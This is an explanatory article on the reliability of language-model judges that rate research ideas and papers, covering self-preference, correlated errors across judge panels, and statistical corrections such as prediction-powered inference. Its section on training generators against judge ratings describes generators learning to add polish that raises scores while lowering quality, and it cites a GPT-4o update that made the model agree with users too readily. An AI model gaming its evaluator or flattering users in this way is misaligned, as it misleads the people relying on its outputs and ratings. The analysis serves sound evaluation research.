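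Untried ideas have no known correct ratings to check a judge against, and their prose can reveal who wrote them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the prose by having each of ten models repeatedly pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200. All ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

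Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the harshness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, left a self-preference of 0.003 points.

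That average may hide differences between judges, because an analysis of all ten found that self-preference varied considerably among them. The adjustment also uses the models' own ratings to measure quality, so if all ten overrate the same kind of idea, it counts their shared bias as quality.

Labels had a clearer effect. Calling a selection "your own" rather than another model's raised its score by 0.43 points. The team repeated this test with 90 research proposals, after Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them in a common style. On a ten-point scale, the "your own" label raised novelty by 0.24 points and the overall score by 0.20, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The proposals' true authorship made no significant difference, but the team had deliberately compared proposals that the judge had already scored similarly, so this isn't independent evidence against self-preference.

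Rewriting ideas in a common style also helps show what a judge is responding to. If the judge no longer prefers its own proposals, the original prose was probably the cause. If it still does, it may prefer the ideas themselves, whether or not that preference is justified.

Self-preference was also small in *AgentLens* (2026), where GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of coding attempts, with one attempt from each model in every pair. Both preferred GPT-5.5's work, and their average verdicts differed by about 4% of the scale.

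### AI text in general

A model judge may favour AI text even if it has no special preference for its own. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than matched human-written ones. People then compared the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of AI. They chose the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the AI paper in 10, with three ties.

That split could easily be chance, and choosing the pairs with the largest gaps favours those in which the AI paper scored high by luck. The result still suggests that people didn't share the models' strong preference.

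### Panels that share errors

Using judges from several developers should cancel their individual biases, but not a bias they share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items. The correct answer to each item was the most common choice among 100 people.

The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those.

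Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But Kohli found that differences in how much people disagreed about each item explained little of the shortfall. Nine models were also equivalent to only two independent judges on pairs of chatbot responses from RewardBench.

AI reviewers of research also agree more with each other than with people. In Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, AI reviewers' scores for conference papers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Similarly, both model judges in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues favoured generated research questions over the real ones that experts preferred, so averaging the judges' scores would not have removed the bias.

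### One judge for a whole field

Suppose an unusual but good proposal has a 30% chance of being accepted by each of five funders. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all five reject it is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If they all rely on one model that always gives the same verdict, the probability is 70%. The average funder is no worse at judging proposals, but if the model rejects a good idea, none of the five will fund it.

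LLM judges may undervalue novel ideas. Kousha and Thelwall describe a study by Machado of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Proposals that human reviewers considered more novel were more likely to win funding from people, but not more likely to win when GPT-4o compared them. The study was small and tested an older model, so this evidence is only preliminary.

Model reviewers also seem to look for different things from human reviewers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) analyzed 18,000 conference reviews and found that AI-written reviews cited different strengths and weaknesses from human ones. Baumann and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers were 37% more similar to one another than human reviews were. If one model reviewed a whole field, researchers would get less varied advice and have a strong reason to tailor their papers to it.

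Rewriting a paper can mislead AI reviewers into scoring it higher, though the same changes don't work on all of them. Baumann and colleagues found that automated rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average without improving the science. It also made the papers more alike. Li and colleagues found less consistent gains, which depended on the models that did the rewriting and reviewing. More elaborate rewriting didn't reliably produce larger gains.

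### Human raters have biases too

Human reviewers who can see authors' names may favour famous people, universities and companies, although *Need or Reputation?* (2026) notes that the effect varies by field and method. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey preferred to pursue hypotheses like their own. Fake references and rich formatting can sway both people and models, according to earlier work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

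Models may be less biased than people in some respects. Wen and colleagues found that when the more mathematically complex of two methods had performed worse, the complexity often misled human experts but not the trained model. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people rate the same research lower when its abstract is in non-native-like English, but they did not find this effect in the six models they tested. However, they compared models with people only on the original papers, so their test can't show whether human reviewers would react less than models to a confident tone.

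Human raters' biases also differ more from one rater to the next than models' biases do. By Kohli's measure, the human raters' votes were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while the nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. Combining votes can therefore cancel more of the individual errors in a human panel.

### Remedies

Swapping the order of ideas is the best-supported remedy for position bias, and choosing a stronger judge can reduce the bias before any correction. Leaving out names and authorship labels takes almost no effort and removes a known influence. This may not be enough if the model can still infer who wrote the idea, which Chae and colleagues did not test.

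Standardising style can help too. *Beyond the Surface* reports that changing the style of responses reduced self-preference. In proposals, it makes sense to standardise excessive hedging, because adding hedges to confident papers lowered their scores with all three models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested. But some hedges are there because a method may fail, and removing those would make the proposal less honest. The rewriter also matters. When Li and colleagues asked for several improvements in presentation at once, Claude Opus 4.8's versions gained substantially and GPT-5.5's hardly gained at all. A funder should therefore use the same rewriter for every proposal and check that the meaning hasn't changed.

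Stricter instructions are less useful. In Li and colleagues' study, they lowered scores by an average of 1.36 points but left the reviewers about as sensitive to presentation as before. Adding judges also helps little. Five of Kohli's judges were equivalent to almost two independent ones, and adding four more raised that number by only about 0.2. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when given the correct answers.

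## What can go wrong when model ratings are used as data, and how can it be corrected?

Teams use model ratings to pick ideas, to compare groups of ideas (such as AI-written and human-written ones), and to train systems that write ideas. The same rater can be good enough for one of these purposes and badly misleading for another.

### Picking ideas

Suppose a model's ratings correlate with true quality at 0.35, about the highest correlation with scientists' ratings in the survey by Bao and colleagues. If ratings and quality follow a bell curve, an idea rated z standard deviations above the mean is on average 0.35z standard deviations better than the mean. The highest of 100 ratings is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated idea is on average about 0.9 standard deviations better than a random one, compared with about 2.5 for a perfect rater's pick.

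A gain of 0.9 standard deviations is worth having when ratings cost almost nothing. But the winning idea's rating makes it look nearly three times as far above average as it is, so a funder shouldn't treat that rating as a forecast. Rating many more ideas improves the winner only a little. The top-rated of 10,000 ideas would be about 1.3 standard deviations better than average, while a rater with a correlation of 0.59 would pick a slightly better idea from only 100.

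### Comparing groups of ideas

Errors that make a rater choose the wrong individual ideas can cancel out when its ratings are averaged. If the errors are unrelated to who wrote each idea, even a correlation of 0.35 is enough to show which of two groups has better ideas on average, given enough ideas.

A rating error that favours one group can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose human ideas are really better by 0.3 standard deviations. This rater's scores would put them ahead by only 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.1 standard deviations of its ratings. If it also gives every AI idea a bonus of 0.2, the AI ideas come out ahead by about 0.1. With 100 ideas in each group, that false lead would look like chance. With 5,000 in each, it would be almost five standard errors from zero, so collecting more ratings makes the wrong answer more convincing. The same bonus would not harm a team choosing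 only among AI ideas, because every idea would get it.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how far a judge's errors can distort results based on yes-or-no verdicts. If a judge is correct 90% of the time, its mistakes could all go in one direction, making its approval rate for a system up to 10 percentage points too high or too low. The mistakes could go in opposite directions for two systems, so the judge is only guaranteed to rank them correctly if their true approval rates differ by more than 20 points.

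### "LLM hacking"

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead researchers to false conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, using several prompts for each task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted the model labels as misleading if they changed whether the difference was statistically significant, or reversed its direction.

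The table shows the percentage of hypotheses with each kind of error. The overall risk is the average of two rates: the rate of false differences, and the combined rate of missed and reversed differences.

| Source of labels | False difference | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 32 | 4 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 | 32 | 5 | 32 |
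| Llama 3.2 1B | 26 | 59 | 16 | 50 |
| Random labels | 8 | 93 | 4 | 53 |

An analysis that uses random labels misses nearly every real difference between groups but seldom finds a false one. Analyses that used GPT-4o's labels found false differences three times as often as those with random labels, so its mistakes must have been related to the groups being compared. Accurate labels gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, the risk was still 16% with labels that had an accuracy score (weighted F1) of 96%.

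The 31% figure comes from models of 2024 and 2025, and it counts a change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 as a wrong conclusion even though the evidence has hardly changed. Errors were most common near the significance threshold but also occurred far from it. The tasks involved labels such as topic and political stance, so the figure isn't an estimate for ratings of ideas.

The term "LLM hacking" covers both accidental and deliberate errors. By trying different models and prompts, a researcher who wanted a particular result could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real one existed, and for 69.7% when Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models. The researcher could also reverse real differences in 68.3% of cases. Teams that compare idea-writing systems have the same freedom to choose models and prompts. When Sternlicht's team changed one judge's prompt,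 a stronger system's clear lead in novelty disappeared.

### A false finding despite good agreement

Researchers often defend model ratings by reporting that they agree well with a sample of human ratings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how this defense can fail, using 860 essays by US students learning English. The essays covered four topics, and trained raters had given the essays on each topic nearly equal average scores (p = 0.47). Six models from different developers also scored every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores.

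On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the models' average scores agreed with the human scores with a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers usually call "substantial". A test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points out of 5 and underrated those on another by 0.06. Biases this small hardly affect kappa, but they can create a difference between averages of hundreds of essays.

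Better agreement can make this problem worse. In Arawjo's simulations with biased judges and five-point scores, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with less random error gives more precise averages, which makes a small bias more likely to look like a real difference.

Bias can also hide a real difference. In an example with invented data, Arawjo compared two versions of a feedback-writing tool, one of which produced shorter and better text. The judge favored longer text, which almost exactly cancelled the true improvement of 1.5 points out of 25. Its scores therefore showed no benefit, even though their agreement with human scores was 0.83.

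### Training a generator on the ratings

Developers now use judges' verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning and to filter synthetic training data, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes. Training can then shift a generator's ideas to suit the judge, which can't happen when a funder only chooses among existing ideas.

Suppose a judge adds 1 point for each standard deviation of quality and 0.5 points for each standard deviation of polish. In the original pool of ideas, quality and polish are unrelated, so the judge's scores have a high correlation with quality, 1/√1.25, or 0.89. Now suppose the generator learns to add polish, and each standard deviation of added polish lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations because it crowds out useful detail. The score still rises by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points, so training rewards the change. After four standard deviations of added polish, the average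 score is 1.2 points higher and the average quality is 0.8 standard deviations lower. The problem doesn't show up in the correlation of 0.89, which was measured before anyone had written ideas with that much polish.

Automated rewriting has already raised AI reviewers' scores for conference papers without improving the science. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, mention a well-known case outside research, in which OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o on users' feedback and this made the model agree with users too readily. They relate it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

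Their own experiment tested a milder form of optimisation. At Duke University, 63 researchers each rated six AI ideas and one idea written by a person. The team adjusted a model evaluator to match these ratings and used it to choose six ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100. A few weeks later, the researchers rated the new selection and, without warning, the same human idea again. The new selection seemed better, but the gain disappeared once the team corrected for changes in the researchers' ratings of the repeated idea.

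The adjustment may still have been useful. Ratings of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the correction was uncertain. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas were the same in both rounds, which left less room for improvement. Without the repeated idea, though, the team couldn't have told whether higher ratings came from better ideas or more generous raters.

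A team that trains a generator needs new expert ratings as training proceeds, because ratings of earlier ideas can't reveal a weakness in the judge that the generator learns to exploit only later.

### An expert sample from the same ideas

The basic check is to have experts rate some of the same ideas the model rates, because a test on other material can be misleading. Sternlicht and colleagues point out that developers often validate novelty judges on human-written papers and then use them on generated ideas, where the judges behave differently.

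The sample should be random within each group. If a team picks the ideas that look interesting, or only those the model rated highly, the model's errors on them may not be typical. Experts should not see who wrote an idea or how the model scored it, since either could influence their ratings. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per group and treats 15 as the minimum. The team should also finish adjusting the judge's prompt before using this sample. Otherwise, the team may fix the errors in the sample and leave similar ones in other ideas.

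### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to test whether a model could replace one of a team's experts. The test leaves out one expert at a time and compares how closely the model and that expert each match the remaining experts. It needs at least three experts and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three experts give an idea 6, 7 and 9, and the model gives it 7. Leaving out the expert who gave 9 leaves scores of 6 and 7. The model's typical (root mean square) distance from those scores is 0.7 and the left-out expert's is 2.5, so this comparison counts in the model's favor. If the expert who gave 7 is left out instead, the model and that expert have the same score, and the tie counts in favor of both.

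The test calculates the share of ideas on which the model was at least as close as the expert, and the share on which the expert was at least as close as the model. The model beats that expert if its share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus a small allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it beats at least half of the experts, after a correction for testing several at once. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt, but this count is generous because six models and four prompting methods gave each dataset many chances.

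This test can make a rater look good even if it gives every idea the average score, and so can the average difference that Shen and colleagues reported for their novelty scorer. The test does this when experts' scores correlate with each other below 0.5, and grant reviewers' scores in the study by Thelwall and colleagues correlated at only 0.24. If those scores followed a bell curve, a rater that always gave the average score would beat a left-out reviewer on about 61% of applications with three reviewers each, and could pass the test without distinguishing good applications from bad ones.

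*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer version of the test that is harder to pass for a rater that gives every item the same score. It repeatedly draws a panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one of them with the model's, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. The model passes if the test can rule out more than a small increase in disagreement, 10% by default. A constant score adds no information, so it lowers agreement, halving Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores and panels of three. A constant rater can therefore pass only where the experts' own alpha is below about 0.17. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where the experts' alpha is at least 0.2, which excludes those cases.

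The newer test doesn't require the same experts to rate every item, so it suits funders whose reviewers each see different proposals. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

Passing either test does little to guarantee that a model's ratings are reliable for comparing groups. The ratings can be as close to the experts' as another expert's would be on most ideas, and still be slightly biased towards AI ideas. Baumann and colleagues found that using models that passed the original test could still lead to false conclusions.

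### Repeated runs and varied prompts

Repeating a judgement shows how much it varies by chance. For 43% of pairs in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), one judge's probability of choosing the first item was between 20% and 80%, so a single answer on those pairs meant little. If a judge prefers one idea with a probability of 70%, a single run gives the opposite verdict 30% of the time, and a majority of five runs does so 16% of the time.

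Repeating a rating can't remove a bias that is present in every run, and it may not improve accuracy much. When Sternlicht and colleagues asked for one verdict instead of three on each individual idea, judges' scores changed by less than 5 points. Changing the prompt moved some of the same scores by more than 12 points.

Varying the prompt and the model is therefore more informative. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts before seeing any results, then reporting the findings from all of them. If AI ideas lead with some reasonable prompts and trail with others, the ratings don't establish whether they are better. If they lead with every prompt, the models may still share a bias, which only a comparison with experts can reveal.

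### Correcting an average

An expert sample can do more than expose a bias, because it also gives an estimate of how large the bias is. Write f for the model's rating of an idea and y for the rating an expert would give. For every idea, y = f + (y − f), so the same is true of the averages:

average expert rating = average model rating + average of (expert − model)

The team knows the model's rating of every idea, so it can calculate the first average on the right directly. It can estimate the second from a random sample that experts have also rated. With N ideas in total and n in the sample, the estimate is

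(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

where the first sum covers all the ideas and the second covers only the sample. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The sample is random, so its average difference is right on average, however biased the model is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for yes-or-no verdicts with samples of any size.

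In an invented example, a model gives each of 1,000 AI ideas and 1,000 human ideas a rating out of 10. Experts rate a random 50 from each group.

| | AI ideas | Human ideas | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average model rating | 7.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Model's average excess over experts in the sample | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Corrected average | 5.8 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

Most of the AI ideas' lead arose because the model overrated them more than the other group. The team therefore has to correct each group separately. Subtracting the overall excess of 0.95 from both averages would leave the gap at 1.1. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this principle to pairwise judgements, correcting a judge's overconfidence across many groups at once, such as answers from models in the judge's own family.

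The correction also shows how uncertain the result is. Suppose the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the differences between expert and model have one of 1.5. The variance of each corrected average is roughly

0.8²/1,000 + 1.5²/50

and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The 95% interval for the corrected gap is about 0.2 ± 0.6, so either group could be better. The uncorrected interval would have been 1.1 ± 0.07, which is very precise and wrong.

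In the essay study, Arawjo applied a correction of this kind, and the false difference between topics was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). In 300 repeats, each using human scores for a new random set of essays, the corrected test reported a difference 5% of the time, as a sound test should.

The corrected average estimates the average rating the experts would have given all the ideas, so it keeps any bias the experts have, such as their overoptimism about AI ideas in the execution study by Si and colleagues.

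For yes-or-no verdicts, a team can instead use the judge's known error rates to estimate the share of good ideas, an approach that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops. If the judge approves a share H of good ideas, F of bad ideas and A of all ideas, the share of good ideas is (A − F) / (H − F). When H and F are close, a small change in A changes the estimate a lot. With the average approval rates from SoundnessBench (91.8% for sound plans and 74.0% for unsound ones), an overall approval rate of 80% would mean that 34% of plans are sound, while a rate of 78% would mean that 22% are.

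### Design-based supervised learning

Teams often want to know more than an average, such as whether AI ideas still score higher after allowing for topic and length. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced, corrects the rating of each idea so that the team can use it in a regression. In its simplest form, the corrected rating is

f + (R/π)(y − f)

where π is the probability that the idea went to an expert, and R is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. An idea that no expert rated keeps the model's rating.

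Suppose the model rates ten similar ideas 8 each, experts would rate them 6, and each idea has a 10% chance of being sent to an expert. If exactly one is sent, its corrected rating is 8 + (6 − 8)/0.1 = −12, because dividing by 0.1 makes its correction also count for the nine ideas that experts didn't rate. A rating of −12 makes no sense for that idea alone, but the average of the ten is (9 × 8 − 12)/10 = 6, which is correct.

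When every idea has the same chance of going to an expert, the average of these corrected ratings equals the prediction-powered estimate. The method also allows unequal chances, as long as the team knows them and none is zero. For example, a funder could send experts 40% of the model's top-rated ideas and 5% of the rest, then correct for the unequal chances.

Baumann and colleagues found that this method greatly reduced false differences. A related method, which sends experts the items that the model seems most likely to get wrong, reduced their rate to the intended 5%. However, both methods missed more real differences than simply mixing human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. Some of that loss comes from removing unjustified confidence, since a small human sample often can't show whether a difference is real.

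With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, which was lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

### How much expert work can a judge save?

The benefit of adding model ratings depends on their correlation with the expert ratings, ρ. A refined version of prediction-powered inference gives the model's ratings less weight when they are less informative. With n expert ratings and N ideas in total, it is about as precise as

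n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

expert ratings would be without a model. The table shows what 50 expert ratings are worth when the model has rated a very large number of ideas.

| Correlation with experts | Equivalent number of expert ratings |
| --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 57 |
| 0.59 | 77 |
| 0.70 | 98 |
| 0.80 | 139 |
| 0.90 | 263 |

At a correlation of 0.35, a million model ratings are worth the same as seven more expert ratings. Arawjo advises aiming for a correlation of at least about 0.63 (ρ² = 0.4) and considers a judge too poor to use if its correlation is below about 0.45 (ρ² = 0.2). GPT-6 Astra's correlation of 0.59 in the study by Liu and colleagues is between these two thresholds.

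Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for yes-or-no verdicts. If a judge agrees with the correct verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model it is evaluating succeeds at its task, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5. In that case, no unbiased method of this kind can give a more precise estimate than twice as many expert verdicts would give on their own.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 80 of the 100 answers correctly. If the judge rejects 10 correct answers and approves 10 wrong ones, ρ² is only 0.14, and 100 expert verdicts are worth 116. In the best case, the judge rejects all 20 wrong answers but also mistakenly rejects 20 correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.375, and the 100 verdicts are worth 160.

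The limit also applies when most ideas are bad, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" doesn't change ρ². If experts would reject 80% of a set of ideas, a judge that agrees with them on 80% or fewer can at best double the effective number of expert verdicts. A judge may add little even if its accuracy exceeds the share of ideas with the more common label. A judge with the average approval rates from SoundnessBench would be right on 64% of the plans, more than the 58% that were sound. But its ρ² would be about 0.06, so 100 expert verdicts combined with its ratings would be only as informative as 106 expert verdicts alone.

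In experiments on exam questions and chatbot responses, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings beyond a factor of two unless strong models judged much weaker ones. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped slightly. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task, or when a team has enough data to train a specialised judge. For instance, if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from two to four.
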